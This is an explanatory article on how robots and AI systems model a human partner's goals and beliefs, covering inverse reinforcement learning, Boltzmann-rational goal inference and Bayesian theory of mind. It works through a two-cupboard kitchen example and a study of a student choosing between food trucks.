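# Modelling a human partner's beliefs and reward function: how it is done and when it is worth the cost

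## Modelling a partner whose mind cannot be seen

In artificial intelligence and robotics, partner modelling means giving a machine a description of the person it works with, so that it can fit its actions to theirs. The person might be cooking, driving in the next lane or looking for a file. Much of what determines the machine's best action, such as the person's goals and beliefs, can't be sensed directly. Engineers disagree about how much of this a machine should try to infer. Some build systems that infer a person's beliefs and desires from their behaviour, while others build systems that only learn which responses tend to go well. Richer models usually cost more to build and run, so the practical question is when their benefits justify the expense.

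The term "theory of mind" comes from the study of apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because assuming them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to get at some bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff admitted that this did not settle whether she had a theory of mind, since an animal that had met similar problems might just be completing a familiar sequence. They thought that theories are most useful in new situations and that learned associations work well enough in familiar ones.

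They also considered a halfway position, which they called empathy. Sarah might have attributed a purpose to the actor and then chosen what she herself would do in that situation, without considering what the actor knew. That would be a theory of mind limited to purpose. A fuller one also covers belief, and the difference shows when a belief is false. Psychologists test for it with the Sally-Anne task. Usually, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. A child who thinks only about what Sally wants will point to the box. *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) describes how roboticists have adapted the task for their machines.

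Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, argue that people use theory of mind to plan as well as to predict, whereas most of this research treats it as a tool for prediction. Someone who can predict that a friend will be angry after an hour in traffic can use the same understanding to work out how to cheer the friend up. A machine that helps people needs theory of mind for planning at least as much as for prediction, because it has to choose what to do.

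### States, rewards and beliefs

The vocabulary for this comes from the mathematics of decision-making, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard version. A state describes everything that matters for what happens next, such as where people are standing and which doors are open. An action is a move that an agent can make. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. A reward function scores states and actions by how much the agent wants them. One of the simplest reward functions represents a goal, with a reward for reaching some state and perhaps a small penalty for each step on the way. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

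A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy describes what a person does, and a reward function is meant to capture why. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) uses this distinction to separate two families of learning methods. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the rewards behind observed behaviour, while imitation learning copies the behaviour directly. If somebody moves the mugs from their cupboard to another room, a copied policy still leads to the cupboard. A planner can instead use an estimated reward function, which still favours having a mug, to work out the new route.

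In an MDP the agent always sees the full state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption. The agent gets only observations, which may be ambiguous, and it acts on a belief: a probability for each state the world might be in. It revises the belief with Bayes' rule, which for a hypothesis $h$ and an observation $o$ is

$$P(h \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(o)}.$$

The agent multiplies the probability it gave each hypothesis beforehand by the probability of what it then saw if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

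Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the process with a robot in a row of four squares, running west to east. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts out giving each of those three the same probability. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west, unless a wall stops it. After one try it does not see the goal, so its probabilities become 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. It tries east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Failing to see the goal twice has made the fourth square the most likely, though the robot has never observed its position directly.

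The framework also treats actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. Stopping to ask for directions takes time but yields knowledge, and a good plan balances the two.

To apply this to a partner, a designer puts the person's goal into the part of the state that the machine cannot see. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) does this with a "hidden-goal MDP", in which the assistant sees the world and every action the person takes, but not the goal. The goal stays fixed for the length of the task, and each action is evidence about it.

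From here on, "belief" can mean either the robot's belief about the person's goal or the person's own beliefs about the world, which the robot may or may not represent.

### A person steps left

Suppose a kitchen has mugs in the left cupboard and bowls in the right. A person comes in, wanting either a mug or a bowl, and steps to the left. A robot that knows what is in both cupboards can fetch one item and has to decide which to bring.

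Researchers have built and tested richer versions of this scene. Fern and colleagues' version had two shelves of ingredients behind doors, only one of which could be open at a time, and a person who might be cooking any of eight recipes. In *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), a robot in a simulated home sees someone walk towards a cabinet and has to work out what they want from it. The two-cupboard kitchen is simple enough to keep in mind and still separates the main options.

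The robot can infer the person's goal by estimating how likely a step to the left would be under each possible goal. It infers that the person probably wants a mug. This is roughly Premack and Woodruff's empathy position, because the robot attributes a purpose to the person and assumes that they have all the information it has about the cupboards.

Alternatively, the robot can infer the person's goal and beliefs together. If the bowls used to be on the left and someone rearranged the shelves while the person was away, a step to the left could mean that the person wants a bowl and is about to open the wrong door. To allow for this, the robot must track more combinations of goal and belief, and it needs some evidence about what the person has seen. It may then be able to bring a bowl to someone who wants one but is walking towards the mugs.

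A compressed surrogate, a small learned summary that replaces the full model, takes less computation. After a week of breakfasts, the robot might store a few numbers that summarise the person's recent behaviour and use them to adjust its fetching. None of these numbers has to correspond to a desire or belief.

A black-box model predicts the person's actions from past recordings, without assumptions about why they act. If the person steps left, the model might assign a high probability to them opening the left cupboard next. The robot then plans around that prediction, much as it would plan around a door swinging shut.

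Finally, the robot can do without a partner model and treat the person as part of the kitchen. It tries fetching mugs and bowls on different occasions, records how well each attempt turned out, and learns how to respond when the person steps to the left.

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), compares three of these five: learning a response directly, a black-box predictor, and a theory of mind, which here means assuming that the person maximises a reward function with unknown weights. Ho and colleagues make a similar division in human psychology, contrasting theory of mind with two less demanding substitutes: statistical prediction of what other people will do, and simple reinforcement of actions that have had good effects on those people. The divisions are less clear in working systems. For example, the robot that Puig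 and colleagues built uses a neural network to propose goals quickly, then a planner to reject those that do not fit what the person did.

### Four costs

Comparing these options fairly means counting four kinds of cost, and a method that is cheap on one is often expensive on another.

Interaction data is the amount of observation or trial and error with people that a method needs before it is useful. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review an example from a simpler problem, predicting which of two gambles people will choose. In a 2015 competition that supplied 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built on psychological theory tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With about 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing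 psychological theory, although a model that mixed the classic theories matched the network and reached good accuracy with far less data. Choosing between gambles is very different from sharing a kitchen, and nobody in those experiments was reacting to a robot.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Recordings of people's everyday behaviour are comparatively easy to collect. Some methods also need data from the robot acting alongside people while it still performs badly, and may need the robot to try actions it currently rates as poor. In the driving simulations of Swamy and colleagues, the learner with no model of the human needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others.

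The robot must also do some computation at the time of acting, between seeing the step to the left and moving. Inferring goals by planning for each candidate is slow when there are many candidates, as Puig and colleagues point out, whereas a trained network answers almost at once. The robot must then choose how to help. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the optimal assistance in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

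That is a worst case, and approximations can do well. Fern and colleagues also tested a game in which an assistant opens doors for someone crossing a grid. With simulated users, a short-sighted rule took about 0.03 seconds per action and saved 54% of the user's actions. The deepest search they tried took 2.6 seconds and saved 62%. Whether the extra eight percentage points justify more than eighty times the computation depends on how long the user is willing to wait for the assistant to act.

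Design effort is the human work of listing the possible goals, deciding which beliefs to allow for, and writing a planner that behaves roughly as a person would. Inferring goals this way, usually called inverse planning, often relies on hand-made shortcuts to run fast enough. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler, purpose-built solutions could have handled all of their test problems. One of those problems was predicting which folder a computer user wants to open. An existing hand-built predictor needed 1.37 clicks on average, and their assistant reduced this to 1.23 with simulated users. The Windows default needed 2.6 by an earlier measurement, so the hand-built predictor had already achieved most of the reduction. The general framework may, however, save designers from starting from scratch for every new task.

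Researchers disagree about how far that prospect holds. Puig and colleagues report that inverse planning often beats direct prediction in unfamiliar scenarios, because a planner can compute what a sensible person would do there. Hellou and colleagues conclude from their survey that probabilistic models of the mind generalise poorly beyond the situations they were trained on. Both could be right, because a planner can cope with a rearranged kitchen but cannot infer that the person has come in to fix the hinge if its designer listed only goals involving mugs and bowls.

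The last drawback is that wrong assumptions can cause harm. The assumption that people are rational, which economists and engineers have long found convenient, "turns out to be false", as Ho and Griffiths put it. In the kitchen, a robot that assumes everyone knows where the bowls are will confidently bring a mug to someone who wanted a bowl. Puig and colleagues cite earlier work in which helpers acting on uncertain guesses about the goal undid tasks that the person had already finished. Black-box predictors rely on the assumption that people will keep behaving as they did in the recordings, but the robot's presence may itself change how they behave.

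### Predicting, knowing and helping

Understanding a partner involves at least three separate achievements, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

A robot can predict what a person will do without knowing what they want. For example, it can predict that someone who steps left will open the left cupboard, whether they want a mug or are looking for a bowl in the wrong place. If the robot is tested only on predicting the next action, its score will be the same in both cases.

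A robot that knows what someone wants must still decide how to help. If the person is closer to the cupboard than the robot is, the robot would only get in their way by fetching the mug. Fern and colleagues had twelve computer science students cook with two versions of their kitchen assistant. Both versions started from the same model of how people behave but chose their actions differently. One tended to wait until a single recipe was far more likely than the rest, and it saved the students 54% of their actions. The other compared the likely consequences of each available move, stepped in sooner, and saved 64%. The sample was small and the savings varied a good deal, but the model of the person cannot explain the difference because both versions shared it. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that better predictions of a human did not always give the robot better plans.

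A robot can sometimes help without knowing a person's full goal. Puig and colleagues describe a person who has taken two forks out of a cabinet. The robot infers that the person is setting a table for two but cannot tell whether it is the dining table or the coffee table. It hands them two plates, which they will need at either table.

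## Inferring what a person wants

One reason to estimate a person's reward function, instead of just recording what they do, is that a reward function can be much shorter than a full list of actions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. A policy for that grid has to give an action for each of the 16,384 squares, but the reward function needed only 64 numbers, one per block of squares, and most of them were zero. They write that reinforcement learning, in which machines learn to act by collecting reward, presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A reward function can still be hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well, so they set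 out to learn one from demonstrations.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assumes that a taxi driver weighs up motorways, side streets and sharp turns in the same way whatever the destination. The weights are therefore transferable, so a single set learned from many trips can predict a trip to somewhere new. A model that stores the probability of each turn has to learn separate probabilities for every destination, and more for conditions such as road closures, so it has very little data for most of them.

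A reward function is probably most useful to an assistant because it also scores actions that the person never takes. A policy copied from the person in the kitchen describes how they walk to a cupboard, but not what a robot that could get there first should do. A robot that has inferred that the person wants a mug can predict that bringing one would help, even though nobody has ever demonstrated it.

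### From actions back to rewards

Ordinarily a planner takes a reward function and computes the best policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned the problem round: given a policy, find the rewards under which it would be the best one. Write $V(s)$ for the total reward that the person can expect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards counting for a little less. If the person takes action $a_1$ in state $s$, a reward function fits their behaviour only if, for every other action $a$,

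$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s').$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of robotics lecture slides by Oh, derives constraints on a person's rewards from the definition of an optimal policy. When rewards depend only on the state, the reward for being in $s$ is the same whichever action the person chooses, so it cancels when actions are compared. The action the person took must therefore lead, on average, to states at least as good as any other action would have. Each such condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and computers can solve large sets of these quickly.

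A reward of zero everywhere makes the observed policy optimal, and so do many other reward functions. Ng and Russell chose the one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives, which they called a heuristic. The ambiguity about which reward is correct causes problems well beyond the choice of algorithm.

Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn from a demonstrator without settling which reward is the true one. They describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \phi(s)$. The total of each feature that a policy $\pi$ can expect to accumulate is

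$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below one that discounts the future. The value of the policy is then simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$.

Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It searches for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin of more than some small $\epsilon$. By mixing the collected policies, the learner can then get its feature totals within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's totals, $\mu_E$. If the true weights $w^*$ have length at most one, it follows that

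$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

So the mixed policy $\tilde\pi$ does almost as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, whatever those are. This guarantee requires the features to cover what the demonstrator cares about. If the features miss something, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much that thing matters to the demonstrator.

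Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style at least qualitatively. Most of the learned weights made sense. Collisions got a negative weight when the driver had been careful and a positive one when the driver had been trying to hit as many cars as possible. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. The weight on collisions there was slightly positive, at 0.0094, although the driver had only been indifferent to them. Their method isn't guaranteed to recover the correct weights. A wrong sign matters little if a robot only has to drive like the person, but an assistant that uses the weights to decide how to help might try to cause collisions.

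### People who mostly choose well

People make mistakes, so a strict test of optimality would reject the correct reward function after a single error. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead starts with a prior over reward functions and uses Bayes' rule to update it after each observed action.

This needs a formula for how likely each action is under each reward. For a goal $g$, let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the total reward that the person can expect if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and act as well as possible afterwards. The usual assumption is

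$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, after a formula of the same shape in physics. Better actions are exponentially more likely, so people often make mistakes that cost little and seldom make expensive ones. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable they are. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always choose the best action. After a series of actions, the probability of each goal is

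$$P(g \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g).$$

Suppose the kitchen has mugs on the left and bowls on the right, the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 on each goal, and a step toward the person's goal is worth 2 more than a step away from it. With $\beta = 1$, someone who wants a mug steps left with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88, and someone who wants a bowl does so with probability 0.12. After one step left, the robot gives "mug" a probability of 0.88. Each further step left multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, so a second one raises the probability to 0.98.

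With $\beta = 0.25$, the same two steps raise the robot's confidence to only 0.62 and then 0.73. The robot needs to watch four steps to reach the confidence that one step gives at $\beta = 1$, and by then the person may have reached the cupboard.

A designer therefore has to choose $\beta$ carefully. If people in this kitchen behave as though $\beta$ were 0.25 and the robot assumes 1, then after two steps to the left the robot assigns 98% probability to "mug", when 27% of people want a bowl. It will fetch the wrong thing fairly often while estimating only a 2% chance of error.

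With two goals, all this takes a few lines of arithmetic. When a reward function has many adjustable weights, nobody can list all the possibilities. Ramachandran and Amir's method instead takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, spending more time on those that explain the behaviour well. This is computationally demanding because each newly proposed reward function requires another round of planning to find its $Q$ values. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that walks through the $Q$ values and works out the rewards from them. Each step is a much simpler computation, and the method scales better than the earlier sampler.

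### Scoring whole routes

Ziebart and colleagues put the exponential somewhere else. In their model, the probability of an entire path depends on its total reward:

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_{\text{path}})}{Z},$$

where $f_{\text{path}}$ adds up the features along the path, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Choosing one action at a time and scoring whole paths give different probabilities when roads fork. For example, there might be three equally good routes from A to B, one that leaves the first junction on its own and two that share a road for a while before splitting. If the driver chooses each action by the Boltzmann formula, the separate route gets a probability of 50% and the others get 25% each, only because of where the fork is. The percentages would be different on the return journey. Scoring whole paths gives each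 route a probability of one third.

The name "maximum entropy" refers to how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the model's expected feature totals to match those of the demonstrators. Many distributions over paths do that, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours particular paths no more than the match requires. To fit the weights $\theta$, the learner repeatedly adjusts them to shrink the gap between its own totals and the demonstrators'. When actions have predictable effects, as turns at a junction do, this search cannot get stuck at a second-best answer.

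They tested it on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The model described each route with 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. On trips held back for testing, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action formula from Bayesian IRL and 72.4% for a rule that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The advantage over the action-by-action formula was statistically significant but small. On these figures, learning the drivers' preferences improved predictions more than the choice between the two formulas did.

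The same model can infer where a driver is going. For a driver who has travelled from A to B,

$$P(\text{dest} \mid \text{A to B}) \;\propto\; P(\text{dest})\,\frac{Z(\text{B to dest})}{Z(\text{A to dest})},$$

where each $Z$ adds up $\exp(\theta \cdot f)$ over all the routes between the two places. The fraction compares how good the remaining options are now with how good they were at the start. Driving west makes that comparison look terrible for any destination in the east. In an example with five possible destinations, a westward start all but eliminated three of them, and the choice between the other two rested mainly on how often people went to each.

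Habits matter just as much in the kitchen. If the person has taken a bowl on nine mornings out of ten, one step left at $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of "mug" only from 0.10 to 0.45, so the robot should still consider a bowl slightly more likely. A second step raises it to 0.86.

### How people read one another

Psychologists came to nearly the same mathematics from a different question. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked how people see goals in each other's movements. They proposed that an observer has a rough model of how a sensible agent plans, and works backwards from the agent's movements to the goal that would have produced them. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged their goals. Baker and colleagues compared those judgements with models with different assumptions about goals,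 including whether an agent might change its goal partway or head for a subgoal first. The results supported a roughly rational process of inference, at least in mazes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe models in this tradition as corresponding closely with human inferences.

Each goal in such a model is a simple reward function, and the likelihood is the Boltzmann formula, so inverse planning is Bayesian IRL with a short list of candidate rewards. The two fields differ more in how they evaluate their models. Engineers test whether the estimated reward leads to good behaviour or good predictions, while psychologists test whether the model's probabilities match those that human observers give. For a robot that has to help, agreement with human observers is encouraging, since people cooperate quite well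 using such guesses. But it doesn't show that the robot has inferred the right goal, because the observers can all be wrong together.

### When the plan fails

The Boltzmann formula describes someone who has worked out the value of every move and occasionally slips. But people make many mistakes because they did not think far enough ahead. Suppose someone carries a heavy tray with both hands to the mug cupboard and finds that they cannot open the door. They failed to get a mug, but they fairly obviously wanted one.

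Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a model of people who plan like this. The simulated person searches for a plan but gives up after exploring a limited, randomly chosen number of states. They carry out the partial plan that looks most promising, then plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is also slightly random and favours states that seem close to the goal. The Boltzmann model instead puts the randomness in the choice of each action.

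Their algorithm infers goals by keeping a pool of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When it observes a new action, it extends only the plans that have run out of steps, then gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the action. When too few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it discards the weak ones, copies the strong ones and tries changing some of them, which can bring back a goal it dropped too early. This saves a great deal of computation because the observer never has to compute a complete policy for every goal in advance.

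The main test was a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems, one of which the agent wanted. In one scene, the agent needs to collect two more keys but spends its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, and gets stuck. The algorithm rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door leading to it, and concludes that the agent wants the blue gem when the agent unlocks the wrong door.

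In a small pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such scenes, six of which involved detours or failure. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new algorithm's and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, even though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had given Bayesian IRL the agent's full route in advance. In one scene, the agent turns back to fetch a second key. People inferred that it wanted a different gem, but Bayesian IRL still rated the original one as more likely, because Boltzmann noise makes it quite likely that an agent will undo its last few moves for no reason.

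The speed and accuracy results are more mixed than the headline result. In the maze, with three-quarters of the route visible, the algorithm ranked the right gem first 74% of the time and took 0.86 seconds per step on average. Ordinary Bayesian IRL, without the advance information, took 154 seconds and did no better than chance, because its planning never converged. But in a much smaller taxi problem, with only 125 states, Bayesian IRL was faster and at that stage more accurate, by 92% to 67%. The two-cupboard kitchen is smaller still, so the simple formula is probably all a robot needs there.

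These tests also somewhat favoured the new algorithm, because its own model of planning had generated the imperfect routes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tried it on routes produced by five people, 30 from each. It picked the right goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a puzzle with five candidate goals, where lettered blocks are stacked into words. In both cases, the designer still had to supply the list of candidate goals.

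### Bodies, rivals and shared burritos

Most of these experiments treat the person as a dot on a grid, but three studies from 2026 go further. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) gave the agent arms, legs and a world with gravity. Their model, GenEA, makes a plan exponentially less likely the more kinetic energy it takes, so it is closely related to the maximum-entropy formula. It can also find plans that exploit physics, such as pulling out one block so that the others drop into place.

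Shah and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments, each with 60 participants. In the first, participants either saw someone start to rearrange blocks and judged which of two structures the person was aiming for, or saw the finished structure and judged which of two first moves had led to it. GenEA's outputs correlated with their judgements at 0.88. In the second, participants judged whether the builder had used one hand or two, and the correlation was 0.93. In the third, they rated the difficulty of obstacle courses, and the correlation was 0.91. A version of the model without gravity did worse in all three experiments. Only the first experiment is about goals, and choosing between two structures is much easier than the choice a robot would face in somebody's home.

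Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, studied a harder problem, with 36 possible goals and two agents. In their animations, two simple shapes push objects around while cooperating, competing or ignoring each other. The model, called SIMPLE, proposes goals, strengths and a relationship for the pair, simulates what would happen, and compares the simulated movements with those in the animation. Two hundred people judged 100 animations, with 20 people rating each. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with their judgements at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, and no other model tested reached 0.6.

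The researchers generated the animations from known goals, so they could also check whether people and SIMPLE were right. People identified the goal 78% of the time, so a model that matched their judgements perfectly would still have been wrong in more than a fifth of cases. SIMPLE did worst when both agents wanted the same object in different places. It was right in 59% of those cases, compared with 76% for people, and often inferred that one agent was only trying to obstruct the other. It is also slow because it needs many simulations for each judgement.

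Shah and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.0 and Ying and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, both general-purpose AI models that can interpret images. In both studies, the model matched people less well than inverse planning did. Newer models are far better than either, so these results are weak evidence of how the comparison would turn out today.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, examines motives unrelated to distance or effort. It uses the example of two people who bite from the same burrito. A standard inverse-planning model would infer that they both wanted some burrito. Most people would also infer that the two are close, because colleagues would have cut it with a knife. The paper's model therefore counts physical effort and social discomfort separately against an action, and the discomfort of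 a risky action shrinks as the relationship becomes more intimate.

In six preregistered experiments, 1,554 people read short everyday stories and judged how much the characters wanted something, how close they were, or how much effort the alternatives would have taken. The model's correlations with people's judgements were about 0.99. Such high correlations are less surprising given that Chen and colleagues averaged over many people and stories before comparing, and fitted the model's weights to judgements from the same experiments, though always on other stories. In a stronger test, weights fitted only to stories about food predicted judgements about things like sharing a bed or confiding a secret almost as well, with a correlation of 0.977. Without the discomfort term, the model barely changed its estimate of what characters wanted when their relationship changed, whereas human readers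 changed theirs.

In the kitchen, a guest may want a mug as much as anyone and still walk past the nearest one because the host has just drunk from it. A robot that considers only the number of steps would take the detour as evidence that the guest doesn't want a mug.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model list what else the characters might have done and rate each option for effort and risk, which the researchers had to do by hand in earlier experiments. This could automate some of the laborious design work in inverse planning, but the inference is only as good as the list. For example, fetching a knife is evidence about a relationship only if the people thought they had a choice.

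## Inferring what a person believes

Whether people thought they had a choice depends on what they believed, but most of the methods above assume that a person knows whatever the observer knows.

Suppose somebody swaps the mugs and bowls while the person is out of the kitchen, so that the bowls are now on the left. The robot sees the swap. The person comes back and steps left. As before, the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 on each goal and assumes $\beta = 1$, so a person has a 0.88 probability of stepping towards the cupboard they think holds what they want. If the robot assumes that the person knows about the swap, it gives "bowl" a probability of 0.88 and fetches a bowl.

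The robot reaches the opposite conclusion if it allows for the person's ignorance. It might assign a probability of 0.8 to the person not knowing, since they were out at the time. Someone who doesn't know still expects mugs on the left. The robot then considers four combinations of goal and belief, and multiplies the probability of each by the chance that a person with that goal and belief would step left.

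| Goal | Knows about the swap? | Probability beforehand | Chance of a step left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | No | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |
| Mug | Yes | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Bowl | No | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| Bowl | Yes | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.088 |

The products add up to 0.50, and the two for "mug" add up to 0.364. The probability of "mug" is therefore 0.364 divided by 0.50, or 0.73.

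Watching the person keep walking doesn't help much. A second step left raises the probability of "mug" to 0.79, but further steps can never raise it above 0.8, because someone who knows about the swap and wants a bowl would walk the same way. Different combinations of belief and reward often explain the same behaviour like this. The person's reaction to seeing the bowls is far more informative. If they can see into the left cupboard after one step and then turn right, the probability of "mug" rises from 0.73 to 0.95. A robot that assumed full knowledge from the start would count one step in each direction and return to 0.5.

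### Running a POMDP backwards

The general method treats the person as an agent in a POMDP, who cannot see everything and acts on a belief. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented an early version, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) developed and tested it further. In this model, the person uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs with whatever is in their line of sight, then chooses actions that should satisfy their desires without too much walking. The Boltzmann formula allows for occasional bad choices.

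The observer sees only the action and works back to the rest. Write $s$ for the situation, $o$ for what the person sees of it, $b_0$ and $b_1$ for their beliefs before and after seeing it, $d$ for their desires and $a$ for the action. Then

$$P(b_0, b_1, d, o, s \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b_1, d)\,P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\,P(o \mid s)\,P(b_0, d, s).$$

The factors follow the order of events from right to left: how things stood at the start, what the person saw, what they concluded and what they did. To infer desires alone, the observer adds up the probabilities over all possible beliefs, as the robot did with the two "mug" rows.

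With a longer series of actions, the observer needs to update its estimates after each one. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a simple way to do this when the person knows the true state and only the observer is unsure of it. The observer lists every combination of goal and starting state and gives each a weight. After each action, it multiplies every weight by the probability of that action under that combination, then simulates what would happen next. The list grows quickly, since ten goals and twenty arrangements of the cupboards make 200 combinations, each needing its own plan.

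Planning is also much harder for an agent with beliefs than for one that sees everything. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general. They used approximate solvers, which were enough for their small maps, and note that modern ones can handle some problems with millions of states.

### The food trucks

In their main scenario, a hungry student leaves an office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, then turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

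Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find the Mexican truck round the corner. That truck never appears in the scene, so a method that considers only the places the student walks towards cannot identify it as the goal.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations that varied the trucks, the buildings and the student's path. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had originally believed was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenarios, leaving out five in which no rational student would have taken the path shown.

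The second experiment reversed the problem. Its 176 participants knew which of three food carts the student preferred but could not see where the carts were, and had to work this out from the student's path. They also knew that the two more popular carts might be closed. Each participant judged six possible layouts for each of 19 paths.

Baker and colleagues compared their full model with three simpler ones. TrueBelief assumes that the student always knows where everything is. NoCost assumes that walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and maps features of the movement, such as heading towards a truck, directly to ratings. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' average judgements.

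| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that assumes full knowledge was bound to fail at inferring beliefs, but it also did clearly worse on desires, with a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.91. This is the study's most direct evidence that observers need to consider a person's beliefs to infer their goals. The cart results suggest that a robot could also use a partner model to learn something about the contents of a cupboard it can't see into, by watching a person look inside and walk away.

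MotionHeuristic matched people's belief judgements about as well as the full model did, so a simple rule can be good enough for one question in one setting. But it needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters. The full model's score on desires is also a little less impressive than it looks, because it came from differences between seven basic types of scenario. Within each type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings.

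The animated student had no real preferences, so all these figures measure agreement with human observers. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan efficiently when walking to lunch, which would make such inferences accurate in that setting. They also suggest that observers may wrongly expect the same rationality in other areas of life.

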